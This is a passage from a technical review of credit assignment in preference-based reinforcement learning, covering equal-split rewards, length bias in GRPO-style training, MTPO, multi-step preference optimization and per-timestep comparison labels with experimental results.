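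This can fail if we change one number in the example. Suppose a₁a₃ returns 0 instead of 1, and the old policy chose a₁ and a₂ equally often but picked a₄ only 10% of the time. The guidance reward of a₁ is then 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3, against 1 for a₂. For the second choice, the guidance rewards are 2 for a₄ and 0.5 for a₃. A learner that maximises the sum of guidance rewards picks a₂ and a₄, which returns 1, even though a₁ and a₄ would return 3. Enough episodes with a₁ and a₄ together would fix this, but a learner that has stopped trying a₁ won't collect them. Gangwani and colleagues acknowledge this risk of "deceptive" guidance rewards, although they did not observe it in their experiments, and suggest combining the method with exploration techniques.

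Win-rate labels also go out of date because the opponents improve. Swamy and colleagues therefore reduced the replay buffer from a million timesteps to 100,000 in the experiments with a queue of 100 episodes. At 1,000 steps per episode, the smaller buffer holds about 100 episodes.

### Episodes of different lengths

The lemma assumes that every episode has H steps. The choice of divisor matters when episodes can end early, for example when a walking robot falls over.

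Dividing the win rate by each episode's actual length keeps the undiscounted total equal to the win rate, but discounting makes the total depend on length. At γ = 0.99, the shares are worth 0.63 of the win rate at the start of a 100-step episode, but only 0.1 of it at the start of a 1,000-step episode. The shorter episode with a win rate of 0.1 is therefore worth more than the longer one with a win rate of 0.5 (0.063 against 0.050). When the win rate is negative, the bias favours long episodes instead. A win rate of −0.5 gives a discounted return of −0.32 over 100 steps and −0.05 over 1,000, so the learner has an incentive to prolong losing episodes.

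Dividing by a fixed maximum length creates the opposite bias, even without discounting. If the maximum is 1,000 steps and the win rate is 0.5, a 200-step episode receives a total of 0.1 and a full-length one receives 0.5. With a win rate of −0.5, ending at 200 steps cuts the loss from 0.5 to 0.1.

Gangwani and colleagues rescale each episode's return to between 0 and 1 and give every timestep the full rescaled value, so an extra step never lowers the total reward. This probably helps on walking tasks, where staying upright for longer usually means a better episode, but it would hinder learning on tasks where the goal is to finish quickly.

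### Learning unequal shares

An equal split is a form of return decomposition, a family of methods that turn an episode's result into rewards for single timesteps. Most of the other methods try to learn which timesteps should get more reward. RUDDER, the earliest one discussed here, trains a neural network to predict an episode's return at every timestep and rewards each action by the change it causes in that prediction.

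Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after any action, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. The learner then has no delayed reward to estimate and only needs to average each action's immediate reward. They prove that this requires each reward to equal, on average, the difference between two successive action values. For episode AC under the uniform policy, these differences equal the advantages found earlier, 0.5 for A and 0.25 for C. The equal split keeps the same optimal policies, but the expected future reward after A is still 0.25, so the learner still has delayed reward to estimate. RUDDER needs good predictions of the return, which are hard to make far in advance.

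In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) fit a reward for each state-action pair so that the rewards in an episode add up to its return. Computing the full sum for every training example takes a lot of compute when episodes are long, so they pick K of the T timesteps at random, add up the predicted rewards there, multiply by T/K, and train the model so that the result matches the return.

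They prove that this training objective equals the error of the full sum plus a penalty for rewards that vary within an episode. The penalty's weight is

(1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)).

At K = T the weight is zero, and the method fits the full sum. At K = 1 the weight is 1, and if all episodes have the same length, the best solution gives each state-action pair the average of return/T over the episodes that contain it. This is the equal split averaged over the data. When T = 1,000, the default K = 64 gives a weight of about 0.015.

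In the two-step task with a uniform policy, per-step rewards of ±0.5 for A and B and ±0.25 for C and D reproduce all four win rates exactly. Fitting single timesteps (K = 1) gives half of each reward. But once the policy chooses A with probability 0.9, replacing D with C raises the win rate by 0.9 after A and by only 0.1 after B. If the second state doesn't include the first action, no single reward for C can account for both increases. So a win rate can't always be written as a sum over timesteps, even when the hidden points that determine it can.

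Ren and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking tasks, with 30 runs per method. It usually produced better policies than Gangwani and colleagues' uniform redistribution, but a version without the penalty did worse in most tasks. With one return for up to 1,000 timesteps, many reward functions fit the data, and the penalty helped select among them by favouring smooth ones. These results favour learned shares with a weak preference for equal ones. However, the returns in these tasks were sums of per-step rewards by construction, which suits a method that fits such a sum.

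### Giving every token the full result

In language-model training, GRPO also gives every token in a response the same credit, but each token gets the full advantage of the response rather than a fraction of it.

Multiplying each token's log probability by the full advantage gives the correct policy gradient update for the whole response, because the response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. If every response had H tokens, dividing the advantage by H would only shrink the update, and a higher learning rate would make up for it. But responses vary greatly in length, and the original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. This again gives each token only an equal share of its response's advantage.

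In a group of four responses, two correct and two wrong, GRPO's usual scaling within the group gives each correct response an advantage of 1 and each wrong one an advantage of −1.

| Response | Length in tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Correct, long | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |

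The update uses the last column as each response's score. Replacing a short wrong answer with a long wrong one improves that score by 0.009, while correcting the long answer improves it by only 0.002. Training therefore favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and suggested that it partly explains why the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, kept getting longer during training. Several popular open-source implementations of PPO also divide by length, although the algorithm's definition does not call for it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simpler training method, where training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

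The size of the effect is less certain. *R²PO* (2026) compared answers to 100 school mathematics problems early and late in GRPO training. Correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. The direction fits the theory, but a 5% change on so few problems could come from a few long answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because correct and incorrect responses roughly balance each other within an update. It argues that the bias matters more in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. When judges supply the training signal, outputs can also be long for the simpler reason that reward models and preference datasets often favour longer responses, as *λ-GRPO* (2025) notes.

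Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, removes the division by length. In the form given by *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the advantage is the score minus the group's mean, and the loss sums the terms for all tokens. Another variant, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in the group has equal weight. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only incorrect ones, then repeated the comparison without the length bias. The performance trends were the same, which suggests that the bias did not cause them.

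Equal weight per token has also drawn criticism. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that under DAPO a response's influence is its advantage times its length. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so they dominate the update. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) makes the same objection, but also objects to averaging within each response, because long and short responses then count equally.

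Whether this is a bias depends on what you compare it with. A response of 1,000 tokens contains 1,000 decisions, and the gradient of the expected score has a term for each of them, so summing over tokens matches that gradient better than averaging within a response, which is incorrect by this standard. The critics want correct and incorrect responses to have balanced influence, which may well make training more stable, but that is a separate goal from following the gradient.

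The same choice arises when a language model is trained on self-play win rates. The win rates in a group add up to zero, so about as much credit is positive as negative. Swamy and colleagues' untested language-model version also divides each win rate by H. If H is the length of the response and each token counts only its own share, short winning responses and long losing ones are favoured, as in GRPO. If each token instead receives the undiscounted sum of the remaining shares, the average weight is about half the win rate at any length, which removes most of the length bias. However, the first token then receives the full win rate and the last one almost nothing.

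## Can a value function assign credit from final preferences alone?

An equal split gives every action in an episode the same share of the win rate, however much or little the action mattered. A value function credits each action with the win rate the policy can expect after taking it. For a history φ (everything that has happened so far) and an action a, this is

Q(φ, a) = E[ r(ξ) | φ, a ],

where r(ξ) is the win rate of the finished episode ξ and the current policy chooses all later actions. The definition uses only final preferences, so nobody has to judge single actions. In the two-step task with a uniform policy, it gives the gaps found earlier, 1.0 between A and B and 0.5 between C and D. In principle, then, final preferences are enough to assign credit exactly. The difficulty is estimating Q.

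### The algorithm behind the guarantee

Swamy and colleagues prove their multi-step guarantee for an algorithm that assigns credit in exactly this way. The algorithm starts with a uniform policy at every possible history and repeats four steps.

1. Compute the win rate of every episode against the current policy.
2. Compute Q(φ, a) for every history and action.
3. Subtract the policy's average Q at each history, which gives the advantage of each action.
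4. Multiply each action's probability by exp(η · advantage), where η is the learning rate, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The output is the average of all the policies produced during training. With η = 1, the first three updates on the two-step task give these probabilities.

| Updates | A | C after A | C after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
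| 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The gap between A and B stays at 1.0 throughout training, because an episode with A always beats one with B. After A, the choice between C and D affects the result only against an opponent who also chose A, so the gap between C and D equals the probability of meeting such an opponent and grows as training continues. After B, the gap between C and D shrinks towards zero, because an episode that starts with B loses to nearly every opponent whatever comes next. The policy therefore learns C quickly after A and slowly after B.

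### Why local updates are enough

The algorithm changes the policy separately at each history, yet the aim is a better win rate for whole episodes. The link between the two is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Let J(π) be the average win rate of policy π against a fixed opponent. For any other policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = Σₕ E[ Qₕ(φ, π′) − Qₕ(φ, π) ].

Here Qₕ(φ, π′) is the average Q-value of the actions that the new policy π′ would choose at history φ. The Q-values are those of the old policy π, and the histories come from episodes of π′.

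This holds because the old policy π can be replaced by π′ one timestep at a time, first at step 1, then at steps 1 and 2, and so on to the end. Each replacement changes the decision at a single timestep, with π′ acting before it and π after it. Q measures the effect of each such change, and the H effects add up to the total. In the two-step task, switching from the uniform policy to one that plays A and then C raises the win rate against a uniform opponent from 0 to 0.75. The first replacement contributes 0.5 and the second 0.25.

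The lemma also splits the whole policy's regret into local regrets, one at each history. The benchmark policy is the same in every round, so its probability of reaching each history is also constant. The total regret is therefore a sum over timesteps of weighted averages of the local regrets. Swamy and colleagues run one copy of Hedge at each history, which keeps each local regret below 4√(T log|A|) after T rounds, where |A| is the number of actions. Summing over H timesteps gives a total of at most 4H√(T log|A|). Their self-play theorem doubles this and divides by T to give a bound of 8H√(log|A|/T).

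This bound limits the number of updates but not the computation each one requires. An episode of 100 two-way choices has about 10³⁰ possible histories, even if the environment adds no randomness, and the algorithm needs an exact Q at all of them. Swamy and colleagues therefore use the equal split with standard algorithms in their control experiments. They point out that natural policy gradient, which PPO approximates, performs the same exponential update for some kinds of policy. That connection justifies the update rule, but the learner still needs a way to obtain Q.

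### A Q-function for conversations

Lang and colleagues designed Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) to estimate such values for dialogue. A state is the conversation so far, an action is one complete reply, and the judge compares the final states of two conversations that began with the same prompt. Since the final state contains the whole transcript, the critic has access to everything the judge will see. A robot's state would need an added record of the past to give its critic the same access.

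MTPO also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy μ, the model before preference training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when they are identical. For a reply y in state x at turn h, the preference-based Q-function is

Q(x, y) = E[ Pr(final state beats π̄) − α Σₖ KL(π‖μ)[xₖ] | xₕ = x, yₕ = y ],

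where π is the policy, π̄ is the opponent, α is the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs from turn h to the last turn. Pr is an ordinary probability from 0 to 1, so a tie is 0.5 and all gaps are half as large as on the scale from −1 to 1. The penalty for the current turn is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Later penalties do affect it, because one reply may lead to situations where the policy departs further from the reference.

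The policy continues from the current state x, but the opponent starts a new conversation from the original prompt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, everything in a Q-function starts from the current state, and Lang and colleagues admit that their choice might "seem peculiar at first glance". They argue that a good policy must beat all alternatives, including those that would never have reached x.

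An example with cyclic preferences shows why. Suppose a policy first chooses X or Y, and after X it also chooses U or V. The judge prefers XU to XV in 60% of comparisons, always prefers XV to Y, and always prefers Y to XU. If the opponent started from the state after X, the policy would learn to choose U there. It would then learn to choose Y at the start, because Y always beats XU, even though Y always loses to XV.

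If the opponent starts from the beginning, its episodes can include Y, and V gets credit for beating those that do. The minimax winner chooses X with probability 10/11 and then picks U and V equally often. A learner that only compares continuations of the same state cannot find this mixture.

### Convergence of MTPO

The performance difference lemma still holds with the penalty. Let J_α(π) be the probability that π beats a fixed opponent, minus α times the KL divergence between whole conversations from π and from μ. The value difference lemma of Lang and colleagues is then equivalent to

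J_α(π′) − J_α(π) = Σₕ E[ Q(xₕ, π′) − Q(xₕ, π) − α KL(π′‖μ)[xₕ] + α KL(π‖μ)[xₕ] ],

with states xₕ from conversations of π′. It works because the divergence between whole conversations equals the expected sum of the divergences at single turns. The learner can therefore charge each turn its own penalty, and the critic predicts the penalties still to come along with the final preference.

At each state, MTPO sets the new probability of a reply in proportion to

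μ(y|x)^(αη) · πₜ(y|x)^(1−αη) · exp(η Q(x, y)).

The first two factors are the same kind of blend that Nash-MD uses for single responses. As with Nash-MD, the guarantee applies to the final policy, and its target is the equilibrium of the penalised game. With step size η = 2/(α(t + 2)), the KL divergence between that equilibrium and the policy at update t is at most

32HM² / (α²(t + 1)),

where M is a bound on the size of the Q-values.

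M is at most the greater of 4αH log(1/μ_min) and 1, where μ_min is the probability of the least likely reply the reference might give. If that reply has 50 tokens, each with probability 0.00001, log(1/μ_min) is about 576. For a ten-turn conversation, the theorem would then guarantee a divergence below 1 only after some 170 billion updates. The theorem establishes that MTPO converges, but its worst-case rate is a poor guide to how long a language model needs.

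### Tests on simulated conversations

Lang and colleagues have the policy produce two conversations from each prompt. A preference model, trained beforehand on labelled pairs, estimates the probability that one conversation is better than the other. A critic takes the conversation so far as input and predicts the final result minus the remaining penalties. It outputs one number per turn, so all the tokens in a reply share one advantage. Lang and colleagues compute this advantage with generalised advantage estimation, which averages estimates made over different numbers of future steps.

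Their main test, Education Dialogue, simulates a teacher and a student. The student has a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion or hands-on activities, which the teacher doesn't know at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the initial conversations, and the researchers used these to train two smaller T5 language models, one for each role. Gemini also labelled pairs of complete conversations, favouring clear, enthusiastic teaching that encourages questions.

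The researchers trained two kinds of single-turn baseline on pairs of alternative replies at the same point in a conversation. In the immediate version, the judge saw the conversation so far and the two replies, and predicted which reply would lead to a better conversation. In the continued version, both conversations ran to the end before the judge compared them. For each kind of label, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model and another with Nash-MD. A further baseline, multi-turn RLHF, used the same optimisation procedure as MTPO, but with a reward model fitted to preferences between whole conversations.

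The table shows how often MTPO-τ, a variant in which a blend of the current policy and the reference policy plays against itself, beat each alternative. Each figure is based on 1,600 conversations and three training runs per method, with a smaller language model as judge.

| Opponent | Comparisons used in training | Wins for MTPO-τ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | None | 90.7% |
| Reward model, single turn | Replies, judged immediately | 64.6% |
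| Nash-MD, single turn | Replies, judged immediately | 75.8% |
| Reward model, single turn | Replies, judged after continuing | 63.4% |
| Nash-MD, single turn | Replies, judged after continuing | 73.0% |
| Multi-turn RLHF | Whole conversations | 58.8% |
| MTPO | Whole conversations | 56.1% |

The advantage over multi-turn RLHF was larger when Gemini Ultra was the judge. MTPO-τ won 71% of comparisons when the teacher model had 770 million parameters and 86% when it had 3 billion. Since Gemini had also produced the training labels, these figures measure how well each policy learned Gemini's preferences. Lang and colleagues say this was the aim, but the result might not carry over to human students.

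The experiment supports comparing whole conversations, but it doesn't show how much the critic contributes. Both MTPO and multi-turn RLHF use turn-level values, and no baseline gives every turn of a conversation the same credit. Such a baseline might have done nearly as well in conversations of about ten turns.

The continued single-turn version measures what actually follows from each reply, but it did no better than asking the judge to guess what would follow. With reward models, the policy trained on continued conversations won 48.5% of comparisons against the one trained on immediate judgements. Lang and colleagues conjecture that the labels became outdated as the policy changed, and that comparing two replies to the same conversation doesn't show how they would fare against other paths. The example with X and Y shows how the second problem could cause harm, but the experiment doesn't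 distinguish between the two explanations.

The other test, Car Dealer, has a known reward, the price at which a simulated dealer sells a car. When the learner could query the true reward or preference throughout training, ordinary reinforcement learning on the price scored 58.4 and MTPO scored 57.1. When both methods had to learn a model from a fixed set of preferences, multi-turn RLHF scored 53.2 and MTPO scored 58.6. These are averages over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.2 or ±0.3. In the first comparison, using preferences instead of prices lowered the score by about 2%, a small but measurable drop. The price, like the preference, depends on the outcome of the conversation, so ordinary reinforcement learning faced much the same credit problem as MTPO.

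### Preferences at every turn

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, assume that a judge can compare two unfinished conversations at every turn, so they don't rely on a single final preference. The policy maximises the sum of the comparison results, and the Q-function adds the result at the current turn to those at all later turns. The Q-function takes a state-action pair from each player as input, and the learner averages over the opponent's pair.

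This changes the objective as well as the credit. Suppose a judge in the two-step task compares the hidden points after step 1 and again after step 2. A earns credit in both comparisons, so its gap over B rises from 1.0 to 2.0, while the gap between C and D stays at 0.5. The best policy is the same here, but it can change in other tasks. For example, a seller's high opening price might look worse after each of the first two turns but lead to a better deal after the third. The seller would then lose two comparisons and win one. Wu and colleagues defend the extra weight on early turns by analogy with people, who usually master simple, early tasks before harder ones.

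They propose two algorithms. The first, Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO), uses the same exponential update as Swamy and colleagues' algorithm. Its worst-case number of updates grows with H⁴/ε², where H is the number of turns and ε is the allowed error, compared with H²/ε² when the only preference comes at the end. The extra H² arises because the reward is now a sum over H turns. The optimistic version, OMPO, predicts the next round's payoff by doubling the latest payoff and subtracting the one before, which reduces the worst-case growth to H/ε. In ten small random gridworlds where the researchers could compute Q exactly, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while MPO needed 2,000.

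Wu and colleagues assign credit much more simply in their language-model experiments. In theory, MPO compares the policy with an opponent who may have followed a different path, but here they sample alternative replies to the same conversation, which is the shortcut that fails in the example with X and Y. In the dialogue experiment, they also compare only the replies, ignoring all later turns. Scoring the rest of the conversation as well improved the win rate slightly in the first two rounds of training, but the final win rate was about the same.

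On MT-bench-101, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, GPT-4o mini rated each turn from 1 to 10. The starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 6.22. The table gives the best score each method reached in three rounds of training.

| Method | Credit comes from | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Best and worst whole conversations | 6.36 |
| SPPO | Win rates of whole conversations | 6.58 |
| Step-DPO | Best and worst replies at each turn | 6.55 |
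| MPO | Win rates of replies at each turn | 6.74 |
| OMPO | Win rates of replies at each turn | 6.78 |

DPO trains a policy on preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. SPPO is an earlier self-play method for single responses. The difference between SPPO and MPO suggests that assigning credit to individual turns helps, although MPO also gets more comparisons from each conversation.

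Different scoring probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Lang and colleagues, who found that training on single turns did worse. MT-bench-101 averages ratings of single turns, which favours replies that are good on their own. Education Dialogue is scored on the whole conversation, and a teacher may have to use a turn to find out how the student likes to learn.

Wu and colleagues also treated each step of a mathematical solution as a turn. OMPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 85.6% to 87.8% on the school problems of GSM8K and from 55.4% to 57.9% on the harder MATH benchmark. A version of Step-DPO that used GPT-4 to find the first mistake reached 86.8% and 58.4%. OMPO needed only a model that can compare two answers, which is easier than finding an error.

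### Learned critics

Estimating values with a learned critic takes less compute, because one network learns from every finished episode and can then score any state. But the critic generalises between states, so its errors can systematically favour some actions, and training on more episodes won't necessarily remove this bias.

In self-play with preferences, a state's value changes when the opponent improves as well as when the policy's later actions change, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the two-step task, the value after A falls from 0.5 under the uniform policy to 0.1 once the policy chooses A 90% of the time, even if C and D remain equally likely. The value after B falls from −0.5 to −0.9. A critic that still predicts the old values overestimates both by 0.4, but it ranks A above B correctly because the gap between them remains 1.0.

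An outdated critic is a bigger problem when preferences are cyclic. In rock-paper-scissors, a critic trained when the policy favoured rock still rates paper highest, but if the policy now favours paper, the critic should rate scissors highest. Lang and colleagues limit this problem by training the critic on new conversations alongside the policy.

### Rollouts from intermediate states

The alternative is to return to a state, try different actions, let the current policy finish the episode several times after each one, and average the results. VinePPO, a method for reasoning tasks published by Kazemnejad and colleagues in 2025, estimates the values of partial responses this way. Zhang proves that comparing two actions with such rollouts gives an unbiased estimate of an action's effect, as long as both branches start from the same effective state and share the same later policy, judge and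 sources of randomness. Zhang treats critics as proxies until someone checks them against such comparisons.

Returning to a state also removes the noise from earlier decisions. In the two-step task, every rollout after A shares the same first choice, so the choice between A and B no longer adds noise to the comparison between C and D. The opponents must still come from complete episodes that start at the beginning, but one batch of these can supply opponents for all the rollouts.

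The number of extra turns and judgements grows quickly with episode length. Running five continuations from every turn of a ten-turn conversation adds 275 turns to the original ten. Comparing each continuation with ten opponents takes 500 judgements, compared with ten for scoring the original conversation. Five continuations may also be far too few. In an episode with 100 equally important decisions, it takes about 50 continuations of each option at the first timestep to reduce the noise to the size of the gap between the options, even if the learner knows every win rate exactly. Later timesteps need fewer because less of the episode can still vary.

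Rollouts also require returning to the earlier state. A simulator can usually restore it. For a language model, feeding the earlier text back in comes close, but Zhang warns that this differs from resuming the exact internal state and can add noise to the estimates. He recommends repeating identical branches to measure that noise. Feeding the text back in also can't undo a purchase on a website or make a human user forget a chatbot's question.

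Without a way to return to an earlier state, the transcripts may not contain enough information to assign credit. Zhang proves this with a hidden condition, such as whether a website is in mode 1 or mode 2, each of which occurs half the time. Suppose the agent always clicks left in mode 1 and right in mode 2, the transcript doesn't record the mode, and every episode succeeds. If right would have failed in mode 1 and either click works in mode 2, clicking left instead of right raises the success rate by 0.5 on average. If left would have failed in mode 2 and either click works in mode 1, clicking left lowers it by 0.5. Both cases produce the same transcripts, so a critic trained on them cannot tell which action deserves the credit.

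## What changes when episodes are also compared from intermediate timesteps?

When final preferences carry too little information to assign credit, the judge can provide more labels. Once two episodes have finished, it can compare them overall and also from later points, such as step 100 onward or step 500 onward. Comparing every pair in a group of eight episodes takes 28 judgements. If the episodes last 1,000 steps, comparing every pair from every step onward takes 28,000. A method that uses these extra labels may beat an equal split or a critic because it has more information, rather than because it divides a single preference better.

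### Labels for the rest of the episode

Yu works out this approach in a single-author draft. The learner runs K episodes from the same starting state, with K = 8 in the experiments. At a timestep t, the judge compares every pair of episodes still running. The label cₜ(i, j) is 1 if episode i went better than episode j from t onward, −1 if it went worse, and 0 for a tie. The credit for the action that episode i takes at t is its average label,

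Aₜ(i) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ cₜ(i, j),

where n is the number of episodes still running and the sum covers the other n − 1. PPO then uses this credit as the advantage. In most of the experiments a program produces the labels by comparing the reward-to-go of the two episodes, which the learner never sees.

In the two-step task, the comparison at step 1 covers the whole episode, so the gap between A and B is still 1.0. The comparison at step 2 covers only what follows, so C beats D whatever happened before. Under the uniform policy, half the opponents also choose C and tie with it, so C averages 0.5 and D averages −0.5.

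| Source of credit | A minus B | C minus D | Credit for C after A | Credit for C after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole win rate for every action | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Equal split | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Exact advantage from final preferences | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Per-step comparisons | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The credit for C no longer varies with the first action, even though the learner has no critic. The credit for A still varies, from 0.75 if C follows to 0.25 if D follows, because a comparison from step 1 includes everything that comes later. In the earlier example with 100 equally important decisions, the first still takes roughly 100 episodes to detect, but the tenth from last takes only about ten.

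### What the update optimises

Yu's main theorem gives the average update exactly, assuming correct labels:

K · Σₜ E[ 1{T > t} · wₜ · uₜ(Gₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

- ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the usual policy-gradient term, and K is the number of episodes in the group.
- 1{T > t} equals 1 if the episode, of length T, is still running at t, and 0 otherwise.
- uₜ(Gₜ) is the win rate of the episode's reward-to-go Gₜ against the reward-to-go of other episodes still running at t.
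- wₜ = 1 − (1 − pₜ)^(K−1) is the chance that at least one of the other K − 1 episodes is still running, where pₜ is the chance for any one of them.

The formula holds because the opponents still running at t are independent draws from the same population, so the average label against them is uₜ(Gₜ). If no opponent is still running, there is no comparison and the credit is zero, which is why the formula includes the factor wₜ. The formula agreed with Yu's simulations of five small random environments to within about two standard errors. Without wₜ, the discrepancies were 14 to 124 standard errors.

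Apart from wₜ, this is the ordinary policy gradient with the reward-to-go replaced by its win rate. Because uₜ is the same increasing function for every state at time t, a better continuation never gets less credit, even when the judge compares episodes that have reached very different states. Yu proves that the update ranks actions by their true values if the environment is deterministic and the policy's later choices are fixed. When later choices are random, the update can get the order wrong, as it did for 107 of 5,011 pairs of actions (2.1%) in 300 random environments.

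### Three distortions

The factor wₜ reduces the credit at timesteps that few episodes reach. With eight episodes in a group, the effect is usually small. The factor is 0.99 when half of all episodes reach timestep t, and it falls to 0.52 when only a tenth do.

Comparing states of different quality can slow learning in the worse states. Suppose the first choice leads to a good or a bad position. From the good position the second choice earns 10 or 9 points, and from the bad one it earns 2 or 1. Under a uniform policy, the better second choice is worth 0.5 more than the worse one in either position. Once the policy reaches the good position 90% of the time, the gap there grows to 0.9, but the gap in the bad position shrinks to 0.1 because both continuations lose to nearly every opponent. The policy then learns very slowly how to recover from a mistake. Final preferences have the same weakness,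 as seen earlier in the slow learning of C after B.

The third distortion is in the objective itself. At each timestep, the update raises the chance that the rest of the episode beats the rest of another one. Yu points out that, unless uₜ is a straight line, these updates need not add up to the gradient of any single objective. They can also conflict with the final preference. Suppose chance gives each episode 0 or 1 point at step 1, and at step 2 the policy can either take a safe point or gamble on 3 points with probability 0.4. Against opponents who play safe, the gamble loses 60% of comparisons from step 2 onward, so the learner always plays safe. But an episode that starts with 0 points has an overall win rate of −0.5 if it plays safe and −0.2 if it gambles. A judge who compares only from step 2 onward therefore cannot reward gambling when behind, as a judge of whole episodes would. The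 same problem affects any requirement that depends on earlier events, such as a limit on total fuel used.

### A critic trained on comparisons

When two episodes are in different states at time t, the label reflects the difference between the states as well as the quality of the actions. In the last example, an episode in the good position beats every opponent in the bad position whichever action it takes, so those labels contain no information about the action and only add noise.

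Yu's remedy is a critic V that scores states and is trained on the same labels. The learner uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict each label from the two scores, then subtracts the prediction from the observed label. If the scores imply a 90% chance that episode i does better, the predicted label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A win (label 1) then gives a difference of 0.2, and a loss (label −1) gives −1.8.

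Subtracting the prediction leaves the average update unchanged because the prediction depends only on the two states and the other episodes, not on the action episode i is about to take. For any fixed state, ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's actions, since making some actions more likely must make others less likely. It still averages to zero when multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on the action. This works only if the critic has not yet trained on the current labels, because its predictions would otherwise contain information about the actions. Yu therefore computes the credit first and updates the critic afterwards.

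On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the critic raised the average final return from 1,481 to 2,196 over ten runs. On the one-legged Hopper, the difference was not statistically significant. Yu also tried a model that scored actions and supplied the advantage without the observed comparison. It learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps, then got steadily worse, finishing at 798 on HalfCheetah. Its accuracy at ranking states stayed at about 67% throughout, so monitoring that accuracy would not have revealed that the policy was exploiting errors in its action scores.

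### How many labels are enough

Yu compared two ways to use fewer labels. In the first, which uses about 10% of the labels, the judge compares all pairs of episodes, but only at every tenth timestep, and the actions in between share the credit from the start of their window. In the second, which uses about 15%, the judge compares each episode with only one random opponent at every timestep. The table gives the final return as a share of the return with all labels.

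| Task and method | One opponent, every step (15%) | All pairs, every tenth step (10%) | Both savings (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, no critic | 98% | 102% | 98% |
| LunarLander, critic | 98% | 102% | 100% |
| HalfCheetah, no critic | 81% | 99% | 83% |
| HalfCheetah, critic | 69% | 77% | 64% |

LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad, needs very few labels. On HalfCheetah, comparing all pairs at a few timesteps works better, because a single comparison gives each action a credit of 1 or −1 that depends heavily on the opponent, while the reward-to-go changes little in ten steps. When the judge compared all pairs at every tenth step on HalfCheetah, the critic's lead over the plain version shrank from about 700 points to about 200. Yu suggests that the critic had too few labels to learn from, but did not test this.

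Even the reduced budget is far larger than that of a method that collects one preference per pair of episodes. Three million steps on HalfCheetah make up 3,000 episodes, or 375 groups of eight. Comparing every pair in each group once takes 10,500 judgements, and comparing them at every tenth step takes about a million. A judge can instead rank all eight episodes at once, which yields 28 labels per ranking, but this still takes 37,500 rankings.

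### Which labelling errors do harm

Yu tested several kinds of judge error on LunarLander, each at a rate that made roughly a quarter of the labels wrong. The figures are final returns averaged over ten runs.

| Type of error | No critic | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Random flips, however clear the difference | 70 | 259 |
| Mistakes mainly between nearly equal episodes | 258 | 261 |
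| Bias towards the episode shown first | 250 | 263 |
| Picking the first episode when unsure | 249 | 263 |

Randomly flipping 25% of the labels halves the average credit, because a label that should be 1 averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Each label is still as noisy as before. Mistakes between nearly equal episodes do much less damage, because the clear comparisons keep almost their full weight. A bias towards the episode presented first does not favour any action on average, as long as the order of presentation is independent of the actions.

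This reasoning doesn't explain the whole table. If a judge picks the first episode regardless of quality half of the time, a quarter of the labels are wrong. This also halves the average credit, because only the other half of the judgements depend on quality, yet the return barely fell. Training with the critic succeeded despite random flips, even though the critic leaves the average update unchanged and so cannot have restored the signal that the flips removed. The amount of noise around the average must therefore matter too. However, training with the critic can still fail. On Acrobot, where the policy must swing up a two-link arm, one of ten runs with the critic failed under a bias towards the first episode, and two failed when the judge picked the first episode if unsure.

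### Language models as judges

Yu also measured the errors of real judges, using two Google language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. They read 2,046 descriptions of LunarLander episodes, each covering some moment of an episode through to its end. The table shows how often their answers agreed with the true reward-to-go, with ties counting as half right. Guessing would score 50%.

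| Judge | Scoring each from 0 to 10 | Ranking a group | Comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

The stronger model was better at ranking but worse at scoring. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half the pairs tied. All three formats were close to chance on pairs of nearly equal episodes.

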